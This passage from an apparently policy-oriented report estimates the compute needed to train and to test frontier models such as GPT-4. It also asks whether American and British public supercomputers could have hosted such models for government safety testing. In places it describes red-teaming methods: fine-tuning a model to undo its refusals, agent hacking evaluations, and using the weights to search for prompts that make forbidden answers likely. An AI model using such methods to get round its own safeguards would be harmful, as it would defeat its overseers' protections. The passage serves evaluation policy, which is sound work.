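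- 25,000 chips × 312 trillion FLOP/s = 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s at peak
- 7.8 × 10^18 × 0.35 = 2.73 × 10^18 operations per second in practice
- 2 × 10^25 ÷ 2.73 × 10^18 = 7.3 million seconds
- 7.3 million ÷ 86,400 seconds per day = 85 days, or about 12 weeks

If it had the whole machine to itself, the same run would have taken 46 days on Frontier or Eagle, 73 days on Google's Oklahoma cluster, just over six months on Summit and nearly ten months on Perlmutter. It would have taken 19 months on a single TPU v4 pod and 26 months on Dawn.

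The 984 British A100s would have needed 5.9 years. This is an underestimate, because the calculation treats three machines in three cities as one. Tursa, which had the most A100s, would have needed almost 13 years on its own.

Epoch AI estimated the number of operations used to train GPT-4 from the reported hardware and training time. Working back from that estimate is bound to give a similar duration, so the 12 weeks for the GPT-4 cluster are not independent evidence of how OpenAI trained the model. Epoch AI's database, *Compute-intensive models*, marks the figure of 25,000 A100s as speculative and gives a 90% confidence interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 for the number of operations.

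That range is wide, but it doesn't change the comparison between the countries. At the low end, Frontier would have needed 19 days and the British A100s 2.4 years. At the high end, Frontier would have needed 101 days and the British A100s 13 years.

The size of the gap depends on which models count as frontier models. Inflection reported using 1.0 × 10^25 operations to train Inflection-2, another 2023 model, so this figure doesn't rely on outside guesses about its hardware. The Frontier supercomputer could have done this training in 23 days, and the British A100s in about three years.

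Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December, was much larger. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5 × 10^25 operations, based on the model's test scores and guesses about Google's hardware. This would have occupied all of Frontier for 16 weeks. Epoch guesses that Google used 57,000 TPU v4 chips, equivalent to about 50,000 A100s. If so, Google trained Gemini with slightly more computing power than Frontier had in total, although the chips were in several data centres.

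Frontier also opened too late to match OpenAI at the time. Workers installed it in late 2021, and Quality Digest reports that Oak Ridge planned to open it fully to users on 1 January 2023. It fully opened only after OpenAI had released GPT-4. While OpenAI was training GPT-4, the largest machine that American scientists could use routinely was Summit, which would have needed six months to train the model.

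### How much of Frontier would a project have needed?

No scientific project could expect to have all of Frontier for seven weeks. The table shows how long 2 × 10^25 operations would have taken with different shares of the machine and rates of utilisation.

| Share of Frontier | 50% utilisation | 35% utilisation | 15% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32 days | 46 days | 107 days |
| Half | 64 days | 92 days | 214 days |
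| One-fifth | 161 days | 229 days | 1.5 years |
| One-twentieth | 1.8 years | 2.5 years | 5.9 years |
| 1 million server-hours a year | 7 years | 10 years | 24 years |

Narayanan and colleagues achieved a utilisation of about 50% on Nvidia chips, but nobody had shown this for a large language model on Frontier. The 15% is a rough estimate for a run on the whole machine with the software available in 2023. It is a little under half of the 32% that Dash and colleagues measured with their largest model, because chips would have spent part of such a run idle.

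At 15% of its peak speed, all of Frontier would have taken three weeks longer to complete the run than the reported GPT-4 cluster at 35%. Poor software could have cancelled Frontier's advantage in peak speed. The run would still have taken months rather than years, and better ways of dividing the model across processors could have shortened it.

The share of the machine that a project received made a much larger difference. At equal utilisation, a project would have needed 54% of Frontier to match the reported GPT-4 cluster. INCITE, the main allocation programme, expected its largest grant for 2024 to be a million server-hours a year. The last row shows what a team could do with that grant, which is 1.2% of Frontier's time, equivalent to about 560 A100s running continuously.

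The largest ordinary American grant was much smaller than Britain's total stock of A100s, but nearly six times what the British quantum chemists had used in Germany. For a research group planning to train its own model, the two countries were more alike than their hardware was, because the group could not have come close to GPT-4 in either.

The difference between the US and the UK was much larger if a government was prepared to override the normal rules. At 35% utilisation, the GPT-4-sized run would have taken 10.4 million server-hours on Frontier, about half of what INCITE had committed to all its projects there in 2023. That would have been a serious loss to science, but the US already had a machine that could do the run. If British ministers had given the run every A100 in the country for 12 weeks, they would have completed about 4% of it.

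Population explains only part of the gap between the two countries. Frontier, Summit, Perlmutter and Polaris together had about 67,000 A100-equivalents, 68 times as many as the British A100s. The United States has about five times as many people as the UK, so it had roughly 14 times as much of this computing per person. These figures support Zoubin Ghahramani's statement in the UK government's review that public investment in AI computing was "seriously lagging".

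### From public to company ownership

Frontier and Eagle nearly tied at a time when ownership of the largest machines was changing rapidly. Pilz and colleagues studied this change over the period from 2019 to early 2025. They searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" in successive 12-day periods and used a language model to extract machine names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages. They checked the candidates by hand and added others from the Top500, company announcements and Epoch AI's list of notable models.

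The dataset includes machines that, when they opened, had at least 1% of the leading machine's peak performance. The analysis of ownership covers the 470 systems that remained after planned machines, possible duplicates and doubtful cases were removed.

Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in this dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest had mixed ownership. The figures don't measure who used the machines.

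The leading company machines grew 2.7 times as powerful each year, compared with 1.9 times for the leading public ones. The 90% confidence intervals, 2.5–2.9 and 1.6–2.2, do not overlap. At these rates, the ratio of company to public computing power doubles about every two years.

The public machine Summit was the most powerful known AI supercomputer in June 2019 and June 2020, and Frontier, also public, was in June 2022 and June 2023. By June 2024 a Meta cluster with about 25,000 chips had overtaken Frontier.

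Governments had not slowed down, and growth of 1.9 times a year was good progress for public machines compared with other estimates for leading supercomputers. Holmen's figures for Oak Ridge's main machines rise from 2.3 petaflop/s in 2009 to about 2,000 in 2021, or 1.8 times a year in 64-bit arithmetic. The UK review reports that the world's fastest computer became 626 times faster after 2010, or about 1.7 times a year. Pilz and colleagues cite a rate of 1.45 times a year for the top machine on the Top500 since 1994.

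Companies pulled ahead largely because they spent more. According to Pilz and colleagues, Frontier cost about $600 million, as did El Capitan, which replaced it as the fastest US government machine on Linpack. They estimate that the hardware for xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion.

The computing used for the largest training runs grew even faster. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that it increased by a factor of 4.2 a year from 2018 to 2024. If public machines grow by a factor of 1.9 a year, the time the best one needs for the largest run slightly more than doubles each year. Frontier would have needed an estimated 16 weeks to train Gemini Ultra, compared with under seven for GPT-4, which fits this pattern.

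After 2023 the gap widened more quickly than the average growth rates imply. Pilz and colleagues found that by March 2025 the largest public machine, which they took to be El Capitan, had 22% of the computing power of Colossus. Microsoft, quoted by Lockwood, described its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2025 as having "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. The Department of Energy plans to put 100,000 of them in Solstice, the largest AI machine it has announced.

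The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and coverage varies widely between owners. Pilz and colleagues found about 43% of Meta's chips but none of Apple's. They think the shift to companies is too large to be explained by these omissions.

They also seem to have undercounted one public machine. In their breakdown by chip type, 64,000 Intel GPU Max chips, almost exactly the number in Aurora, account for only 0.3% of total 16-bit performance. That is about 50 trillion FLOP/s per chip, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 840 trillion. Counted at that maximum, Aurora would be the largest public machine, with 27% of Colossus's peak, and the public share in 2025 would rise by about four percentage points.

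The missing company machines probably matter more. If the dataset contained every public machine but only 15% of the companies' capacity, the true public share in 2025 would have been about 3%, not 15%. That assumption is extreme, but it fits the estimate of 10–20% coverage overall.

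## How much computing does it take to test a frontier model?

Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one. In 2023, 64 A100s could have run a model of GPT-4's reported size through 100,000 short test attempts in under a day. OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 A100s for about three months to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning the whole model would have taken several hundred chips, mainly because of the memory required. The best models of 2026 can work on a single task for hours or days, so a thorough test now uses much more computing than it did in 2023.

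### Four kinds of test

The cheapest way to test a model is to query it through an API. The developer's chips run the model, and the tester needs little more than an ordinary computer and money for the fees. But testers see only what the API returns. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) used to measure whether language models' confidence matched their accuracy. CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) explains that the center dropped this measurement because the APIs of many newer models didn't reveal the probabilities needed for it.

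A tester with a copy of the weights can run inference on a machine other than the developer's. The model then stays the same throughout the test, whereas a developer may update the version behind an API at any time. But the tester needs enough chips to hold the whole model.

Testers fine-tune a model to see what it can do after further training. For example, they might check whether a model that refuses to help with weapons starts to help after training on a few thousand compliant answers.

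Researchers can also study a model's internal workings by recording the numbers that pass between its layers while it produces an answer, then looking for patterns that explain its behaviour. This requires the same chips as inference, but the recordings quickly become large. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each of which passes on 12,288 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 2.4 megabytes per token, so recording every layer for 200 million tokens would take about 470 terabytes. Researchers can save space by recording only a few layers or a sample of the text. Some also train extra networks to interpret the recordings, which can take much more computing than making the recordings.

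The table shows the smallest number of 80-gigabyte A100s that could hold the model for each kind of test.

| Test | Bytes per parameter | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | GPT-4, reported 1.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| API queries | None | None | None |
| Inference | 2 | 350 GB, 5 A100s | 3.6 TB, 45 A100s |
| Study of internal workings | 2, plus recordings | At least 5 A100s | At least 45 A100s |
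| Fine-tuning a small add-on | About 2.2 | 380 GB, 5 A100s | 3.9 TB, 49 A100s |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | About 16 | 2.8 TB, 35 A100s | 29 TB, 360 A100s |

### Fitting the model into memory

Developers usually stored each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. GPT-3's weights therefore take up 350 gigabytes and need at least five A100s to hold them. In practice a tester would use a standard server with eight.

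OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's size. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that it had more than a trillion parameters and used only some of them for each token. The rest of their report was for paying subscribers, but it leaked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the report put the total at about 1.8 trillion and described 16 "experts", or alternative sections of the network, with about 111 billion parameters each, of which the model uses two at a time. *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a summary by the software company Klu, adds 55 billion parameters that every token uses. That would bring the number used for each token to 277 billion, usually rounded to 280 billion.

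This design reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required. The model may use any of its 16 experts for the next token, so the chips have to hold all 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes. That would exactly fill 45 80-gigabyte A100s, leaving no room for the intermediate results of answers in progress. Eight servers, with 64 of these A100s in total, would leave 1.5 terabytes for those results. With 40-gigabyte A100s, which made up most of Perlmutter, a tester would need twice as many chips.

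Storing each weight in one byte would halve the memory needed, but the extra rounding can slightly change how a model behaves. A tester who found a fault, or failed to find one, would then have to show that the result also applied to the original model.

### Why fine-tuning needs more memory

The usual estimate of 16 bytes per parameter comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in training, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. It assumes that the developer trains with Adam, a standard method that adjusts each weight according to its recent history. For every parameter, the chips hold:

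- the weight itself, in 2 bytes
- the gradient, which is the correction calculated from the latest batch of text, in 2 bytes
- a more precise copy of the weight, in 4 bytes, so that rounding doesn't wipe out very small changes
- a running average of recent gradients, in 4 bytes
- a running average of their squares, in 4 bytes

At this rate, GPT-3 needs 35 A100s and GPT-4, at its reported size, needs 360. Dash and colleagues used a slightly different convention, counting at least 14 bytes per parameter for their tests on Frontier. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) notes that the chips also need space for intermediate results and temporary storage, so the real total is somewhat higher.

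Fine-tuning takes little time once the model fits in the chips' memory. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so fine-tuning GPT-4, at its reported size, on 10 million tokens would take 1.7 × 10^19 operations. At 30% utilisation, 360 A100s could do that in less than ten minutes. A tester would need that many chips almost entirely for their memory.

Some fine-tuning methods avoid most of this memory use. The most common, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so only the additional weights need gradients and running averages. If they amount to 1% of the model, the total is about 2.2 bytes per parameter, hardly more than for inference. A variant called QLoRA, published in May 2023, also compresses the unchanged weights to about half a byte each. If GPT-4 is as large as reported, its compressed weights would fit on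 12 A100s, not counting the additional weights and working space.

Another approach is to make small random changes to the weights and see whether the model's answers improve, without calculating gradients in the usual way. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares the two approaches on a model with 13 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning with Adam took 239 gigabytes of memory, while the gradient-free version of Adam that used the least memory took 74, which fits on a single A100. However, random changes give a much noisier indication of how to improve the model.

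LoRA would probably have been good enough for most tests of what a model can be trained to do. But if it failed to bring out a dangerous ability, a tester could not be sure that fine-tuning all the weights would fail too.

### A campaign of 100,000 attempts

Suppose a government team wanted to give the reported GPT-4 10,000 tasks, with ten attempts at each because a model's answers vary. Each attempt takes 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words of questions and answers. The model performs about two operations per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. On 64 A100s at 10% utilisation, the calculation is:

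- 10,000 tasks × 10 attempts × 2,000 tokens = 200 million tokens
- 200 million × 2 × 280 billion = 1.12 × 10^20 operations
- 64 × 312 trillion × 0.10 = 2.0 × 10^15 operations per second
- 1.12 × 10^20 ÷ 2.0 × 10^15 = 56,000 seconds, or about 16 hours

The testing campaign takes about 1,000 A100-hours. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, almost 190,000 times as many as the campaign. In chip time the ratio is closer to 50,000, because training uses the chips more efficiently than testing does.

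Utilisation is low in inference because the chips have to read the weights from memory for each new token. Patel and Wong calculated that eight H100s producing 20 tokens per second for a single user from a trillion-parameter model would use less than 5% of their theoretical speed. Testers have thousands of questions ready and can run many at once, using each reading of the weights for the whole batch. In this example, 64 A100s could read the whole model about 35 times per second, so the team would have to run about 100 attempts at once to finish in 16 hours.

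The 280 billion active parameters come from the same unconfirmed reports as the rest of GPT-4's design. HackerNoon's *The Next Era of AI* repeats a claim that OpenAI trained the model on 13 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training would take 2.2 × 10^25 operations. This is very close to Epoch AI's estimate, which also rests on unconfirmed reports. If GPT-4 used all 1.8 trillion parameters for every token, the test campaign would take about four days instead of 16 hours.

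### What HELM cost

The best published accounts of the resources needed for testing from just before GPT-4 come from HELM, a project to test many language models in the same way. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on 42 sets of tasks, including question answering, summarising and producing disinformation. In total, the models processed 12.2 billion tokens in 17.4 million queries. Testing the commercial models cost $38,001 in API fees, and testing the ten open models took about 19,500 GPU-hours.

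Testing GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through its API as davinci, cost $8,440 in fees, or about 1.4 cents per query. Testing Meta's OPT, an open model of the same size, took 3,400 GPU-hours, or 18 days on one server with eight A100s. Testing BLOOM took 4,200 GPU-hours. A university department could therefore test the largest open models of the time on one such server.

These numbers also provide a check on the 10% utilisation assumed in the worked example. OPT processed 610 million tokens, which implies a utilisation of just under 6%, and BLOOM's was just over 4%. At 5%, the campaign on the reported GPT-4 would take 31 hours. HELM ran on scattered academic machines, so a dedicated cluster could probably do better, but 10% is not a pessimistic assumption.

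Testers also need computing time for preparation and mistakes. Together AI, the company that organised the computing for HELM's open models, reports in *HELM* (2022) that the final run took 20,000 GPU-hours, but that tests and tuning brought the total to more than 60,000. It used idle GPUs in academic clusters. The owners could take their machines back at any moment, so its software had to save results regularly.

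Access to models limited HELM more than computing did. Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia gave Liang and colleagues access to models that were not publicly available and covered the cost. But the team could not test Google's PaLM because they had no access to it.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes later research that reduced HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping almost the same ranking of models. This is useful for comparing models, but less so for safety tests, where a model's success on a few rare tasks may matter most.

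### Tests that last for hours or days

HELM's questions each needed one short answer, but many newer tests are for agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, look at the results and continue until they finish or use up their budget. According to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for a week's work. The 2,000-token attempts in the worked campaign are therefore long enough only for very short tasks.

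Testing a model with a low token limit can underestimate what it can do. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain required more tokens than the last. Older models often got stuck early and gained less from a higher limit, so a government using short tests on GPT-4 in 2023 would probably have missed less than one using them on a 2026 model.

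More tokens don't always help. AISI found that on a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget. The gains were larger in programming and hacking, where an agent can check whether its solution works.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) uses data from AISI's tests on 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt reached the limit, testing one model would use almost 18 billion tokens, more than all 30 models in HELM used combined. Processing those tokens on the 64 A100s in the worked example would take nearly two months.

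This calculation overstates the computing needed, because many attempts end early and agents send much of the same text back to the model at every step. The chips can reuse their stored calculations for that text, but the text may still count towards the token total. For example, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) includes it in its budget of 100 million tokens per task.

The fees are therefore lower than the token counts suggest. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and less than $60 for the most expensive. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model, less than half the cost of testing davinci in HELM.

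Longer tasks take more computing. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026), a blog post citing an AISI paper, reports that the best attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps in around ten hours and cost about $80. That attempt used 100 million tokens, half as many as all 100,000 attempts in the worked campaign combined.

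Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit that measures what agents can do, built MirrorCode to test whether agents can rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. For the main ranking, Adamczewski, Owen and Rein run 30 tasks three times each, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Clark (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours and $251 solving one task that would have taken a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that another attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. If each of the 90 attempts for one model cost between $251 and $2,600, the total would be about $23,000 to $234,000.

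A tester who hosted the model would have to supply the equivalent computing. AISI says a recent model used up to a billion tokens in MirrorCode. For a model of GPT-4's reported size, 90 attempts of that length would take about 450,000 A100-hours at 10% utilisation, or about 0.8% of the chip time reportedly used to train GPT-4. If every attempt used the full 10 billion tokens, the share would be about 8%. Reusing earlier calculations would reduce both figures, but testing on this scale would need a substantial part of a national machine.

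Some agent tests need the tester's own accelerators even if the developer runs the model. In METR's RE-Bench, agents work on AI research problems that involve training or running other models. Hugging Face estimates that one pass through the benchmark's seven problems uses 56 to 336 H100-hours, in addition to the agent's tokens.

Agent tests are also harder to shorten than tests like HELM. Hugging Face reports that choosing tasks of medium difficulty can reduce the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5 without changing the models' ranking much. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models, and running everything eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. Governments can afford such sums more easily than universities can.

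## Could a public system have hosted a frontier model for testing?

In 2023 several American public machines had enough chips to run GPT-4 for testers, even at its reported size of 1.8 trillion parameters, but none was ready to do so. Thousands of scientists shared Frontier and Perlmutter, under rules that gave a company little assurance that its model would stay secret. Summit, which had a protected area for medical data, and Sierra, which ran classified weapons simulations, were better candidates, but OpenAI would have had to agree. Renting part of a commercial cloud would have been easier than using any of them. A US weapons laboratory has since run an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer, so a closed model can move to a government machine if the developer agrees.

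### Keeping the weights secret on a shared machine

A model's weights are files, and anyone who copied GPT-4's could run the model indefinitely without the developer's safeguards. Public supercomputers, though, exist to give many people access. NERSC, which runs Perlmutter, had about 10,000 users in 2023 from some 800 institutions and national laboratories, according to its *By the Numbers*. OLCF, at Oak Ridge, reported 1,676 users and 598 projects that year.

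An ordinary user cannot open another project's files if the owner has set the permissions correctly. But OLCF leaves this to the owner, and it does not guarantee that nobody else will read, change or delete the data if the system fails or someone attacks it. OLCF employees and authorised supplier staff with administrator rights can read everything on the system and log in as any user. Users must also accept a standard Department of Energy warning, reproduced in OLCF's *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024), that allows the department to monitor their files and disclose them to officials of other agencies, "both domestic and foreign". Most scientists can accept these terms because they intend to publish their data. A company whose most valuable asset is its model's weights would probably have refused them.

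OLCF accepts proprietary work. It keeps a company's code and data in separate storage with strict permissions, and users must encrypt them in transit and securely delete them within 30 days of no longer needing them. However, the jobs run on the same machine as everyone else's, and OLCF warns that foreign nationals may be logged in at the time. It refuses accounts to applicants on a US restricted list that covers Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, but not China or Russia. A project can reserve servers for its sole use, but OLCF charges it for the whole reservation even if the servers sit idle.

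Oak Ridge also has a stricter system called Citadel, which it first designed for analysing the medical data of US veterans. OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)* describes how it separates protected projects from the rest:

- Users log in through separate servers, from internet addresses that OLCF has approved in advance, and have a different username for each project.
- The projects keep their data on a file system that ordinary users' jobs cannot reach.
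- Neither the login servers nor the compute servers can connect to the internet.
- The compute servers restart before and after every job, which should clear anything left in their memory.

A copy of GPT-4 would have been much safer under Citadel than in an ordinary project. Citadel now covers Frontier, but in 2023 it was probably available only on Summit. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2023 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2024) lists the projects to which Oak Ridge's directors gave time in 2023. Summit's projects are split between an "enhanced" and a "moderate" security area, while Frontier's are all in a moderate one. The list leaves out projects from the larger allocation programmes, so Frontier may still have had a protected project.

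An outside body has accredited Citadel, but its designers mainly wanted to keep researchers away from other people's private data. Defending model weights against a foreign intelligence service is harder, and OLCF's administrators would presumably still have had access to the weights.

### What testers were allowed to do

The rules at Oak Ridge would have obstructed the tests that governments cared about most. OLCF prohibits classified information on its machines, as well as information on the design or development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. If a tester asks a model how to make a nerve agent and gets a good answer, that answer is prohibited. An archived copy of the policy from December 2020 already made project leaders responsible for knowing whether their work generated prohibited data, so OLCF did not introduce the rule in response to AI. Citadel also permits medical records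 and some export-controlled technology, but apparently not classified information or weapons design.

Tests of hacking would also have run into a rule that bars users from introducing malicious software or getting around access controls, since an AI agent that attacks a simulated company network may do both. A team could have asked for permission on the grounds that the attack would stay inside its own simulation. OLCF reviews requests for exemptions every week, but the examples it gives are for longer jobs and more storage, not for running malicious software.

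Publication rules were another difficulty. Under OLCF's standard agreement for non-proprietary work, users promise to make their best efforts to publish their results in an open journal. Users could pay to keep their findings secret at Oak Ridge, but not on Perlmutter. NERSC, which runs Perlmutter, supports research intended for open publication and does not permit users to produce proprietary results or data. It also bars classified and export-controlled information. NERSC's *Policies*, in a copy from December 2020, had a broader ban on "proprietary research".

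NERSC's rules can be read as allowing a proprietary model if the results are public. A study of GPT-4's political biases might have qualified under that reading. But OpenAI would have had to put the model's weights on a machine whose managers discouraged users from keeping secret material of any kind on it.

Tests of bias, factual errors or arithmetic would not have broken these content rules. The rules mainly affected research on weapons and hacking, where a government had the best reasons to want its own copy of a model.

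### Software, queues and staff

A program written for Azure's A100s would have needed relatively few changes to run on Summit, Sierra or Perlmutter. On Frontier, somebody would have had to adapt it to AMD chips, as Dash and colleagues had done for training. Running a model requires fewer components than training one, however. OpenAI could have adapted its own program, or the testers could have written a new one if OpenAI had explained how the model worked, but they would then have had to check that it gave the same answers as the original.

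The Energy Department's machines had more than enough memory to host a frontier model. GPT-4, at its reported size, would fit comfortably on 64 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. Ten of Frontier's servers, about 0.1% of the machine, have the same amount of GPU memory. Fine-tuning all the weights would have taken about 57 Frontier servers. Summit would have needed 54 servers to run the model, or 1.2% of the machine, because its older GPUs have much less memory.

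ChatGPT is always available to its users, whereas a job submitted to a supercomputer waits in a queue and stops when its time runs out. Frontier's time limits are shortest for small jobs. Under the 2026 limits described by OLCF, a job on 91 servers or fewer can run for only two hours in the main queue. Another queue allows 24 hours on up to 64 servers, but each user can run only one job there at a time.

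A permanent service would therefore have needed special treatment. A reservation would not have been enough, because OLCF cancels one if more than half of the reserved servers are idle for more than 30 minutes. A reservation for ten servers would have been cancelled if they sat idle overnight between testing sessions.

But testers do not need a permanent service, because they can put all their questions in a file, submit a job that loads the model and answers them, and read the results the next day. At 10% utilisation, ten Frontier servers would have taken about 20 hours to make the 100,000 short attempts in the earlier example, which fits into one 24-hour job. The job would have used about 200 server-hours, and the smallest grants from Oak Ridge's directors were for 1,000. Human testers who want to talk to the model could book a few hours at a time. The queue would be a bigger problem for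 today's longest agent tests, because a week-long attempt would have to save its state every day and resume in a new job.

Hosting the model would also have required people to keep it running. OLCF's staff received 3,619 requests for help in 2023 and resolved 97% of them within three business days. That is good service for a scientist with a year-long project, but slow for a team with a week or two to test a model before its release. Few people outside the developers had run a model of GPT-4's size in 2023, so OpenAI or Microsoft would probably have had to send engineers, who would have needed accounts and, on Sierra, security clearances.

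### The developer's consent

No law in the United States or Britain required a developer to give the government its model weights in 2023. A company had reasons to refuse, since each additional copy increased the risk of theft and a government laboratory had little to offer in return. Offering computing time would not have persuaded a frontier developer, which already had more than it needed for tests.

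A government did have secret knowledge about nuclear weapons. Few people outside the weapons laboratories can tell whether a model's advice on building a nuclear bomb is correct, and those who can are not allowed to explain why. A developer worried about such advice might therefore have let the government test its model on a classified machine. The developer might also have hoped to sell the model to the laboratories afterwards.

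Testing an openly released model does not require the developer's permission in the way that testing a closed model does, although a licence may still apply. BLOOM's weights, for example, were free to download. Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers in early 2023, and a leaked copy soon spread online. OLCF forbids illegally obtained software, so a team at Oak Ridge could not have used the leaked copy and would have needed Meta's approval.

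### Which machines could have done it?

The table gives a verdict for each system as it was in 2023. "Possible" means the machine's operators could have hosted the model without major changes to its hardware or purpose, if the developer had agreed.

| System | Open-weight models | Closed frontier models | Main obstacle for closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Yes, with AMD software | Unlikely | Weak protection for the weights |
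| Summit | Yes | Possible, except for tests on weapons | Consent |
| Perlmutter | Yes | No | Ban on proprietary research |
| Sierra | Only for the weapons laboratories | Possible, including secret tests | Consent and security clearances |
| National Science Foundation systems | Yes | Very unlikely | Few chips and many outside users |
| UK regional systems | Yes | Unlikely | Few chips and no agreed safeguards |

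Almost any of these machines could have hosted an open-weight model. A model the size of BLOOM needs about 350 gigabytes of memory, which fits in one Frontier server, two of Perlmutter's larger-memory servers or nine A100s with 40 gigabytes each. Liang and colleagues had already tested BLOOM and Meta's OPT on idle GPUs in academic clusters. But the open models of 2023 were much less capable than GPT-4, so testing them could not establish what GPT-4 could do.

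**Frontier** had the most computing power of any public machine open to researchers, but this mattered little when a test needed only one in a thousand of its servers. Its AMD chips were a drawback, and its users were mostly open-science projects. If Oak Ridge had extended Citadel to Frontier a year or two earlier, hosting a model there would also have been possible after some work on the software.

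**Summit** was slower and older but suited the task better. It had Nvidia chips, and OLCF listed the protected infrastructure among its resources before Frontier opened. The department was about to wind Summit down, so testing would have displaced less urgent work. Testers could have looked for bias, deception or dangerous failures in ordinary use, but would have needed another machine for questions about weapons.

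Perlmutter would have been the easiest of the Energy Department's big machines for an OpenAI engineer to use, because it had the same A100 chips as the reported GPT-4 cluster. The obstacle to hosting a frontier model there was its rules. The department could have changed them, but it had little reason to make its most open computing centre secure when it had other machines.

**Sierra** belonged to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. About 320 of its V100s could have held GPT-4 at its reported size. The machine and its staff already handled the country's most sensitive information, so in principle a test involving weapons design would have caused no difficulty. But civilian researchers could not use Sierra, and the developer would have had to put its weights on a machine its own engineers might not be able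 to access.

The National Science Foundation's machines were too small to host a frontier model comfortably. GPT-4, as reported, would have needed 128 A100s with 40 gigabytes each, which was 29% of the A100s in Delta and about half of those in Lonestar6. University staff ran these machines for researchers nationwide and had no obvious reason to take responsibility for a company's most valuable files. The planned National AI Research Resource would not have changed this directly, since its testbeds were not meant for validating commercial products.

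The **British regional machines** were in a similar position. On the same assumption, the model would have occupied 28% of Tursa's A100s, 40% of those in Cambridge's CSD3 and 62% of Baskerville's. Tursa and CSD3 were already full or oversubscribed. The government could still have cleared part of one machine for a few weeks, and the Future of Compute Review had proposed that companies share models with selected users on public systems. Someone would first have had to decide how to protect the weights. Dawn, which started at the end of the year, had enough memory, but adapting the software to its Intel chips would have been harder than adapting it to any of the A100 machines.

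### Renting a cloud instead

A government could have tested a model in a commercial cloud instead of on a public machine. OpenAI and Anthropic already ran their models in commercial clouds, so either could have placed a copy in a separate section of the same cloud, under the government's account, with the chips and software the model was designed for. The weights would have stayed with a cloud provider that the developer already trusted with them, and the provider's engineers could have kept the system running.

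The cost would have been small. At an assumed $4 per A100-hour, the 100,000 short attempts would have cost about $4,000, and keeping 64 A100s for a month about $190,000. Fine-tuning all the weights would have required about 360 A100s, which would have cost roughly $240,000 for a week. A finance ministry could easily have paid these bills, whereas buying a suitable machine would have cost millions and taken months.

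Secret work was also possible in a commercial cloud, at least in the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces this to a 2013 partnership between Amazon and the US intelligence agencies, for which Amazon built secure computing infrastructure over the following years. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no connection to the internet. The model was for analysts to use, but the same arrangement would have worked for testing.

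US law puts nuclear secrets in a category of their own, Restricted Data. NNSA (2026) announced in June 2026 that it had set up, with Amazon, the first cloud authorised to process secret Restricted Data across the whole agency. Individual projects may have had narrower approvals before then, but an agency that wanted to ask GPT-4 about bomb design in 2023 might have found it easier to get permission on Sierra than in a cloud.

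A government that rents cloud computing still needs consent, and the cloud company still has an interest in the result. Encryption and independent checks can limit what the company sees, but a government that distrusted it would have wanted its own hardware. In 2023 this was a minor concern compared with the delays and restrictions on public machines, and renting was the better choice for most tests.

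### Was API access enough?

Whittlestone and colleagues' argument for offering academics API access also applies to hosting. Most tests measure how a model responds to questions or tasks, and an API returns those responses. The developer can turn off its filters for approved testers and let them use an early version before release. It can also offer fine-tuning through an API, as OpenAI began to do for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. Testing through an API avoids creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

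That last advantage is important. A government tests models partly because it fears what criminals or hostile states could do with them. If it hosted a copy on a poorly protected machine and someone stole it, the test would have caused the harm it was supposed to prevent.

An API normally hides the model's internal workings and lets the developer change the model during a test. Testers with the weights can calculate which small changes to a question make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of guessing at wordings. They can be sure that a refusal came from the model and not from a separate filter. If they fine-tune the model, they can choose the method and the data without asking the developer.

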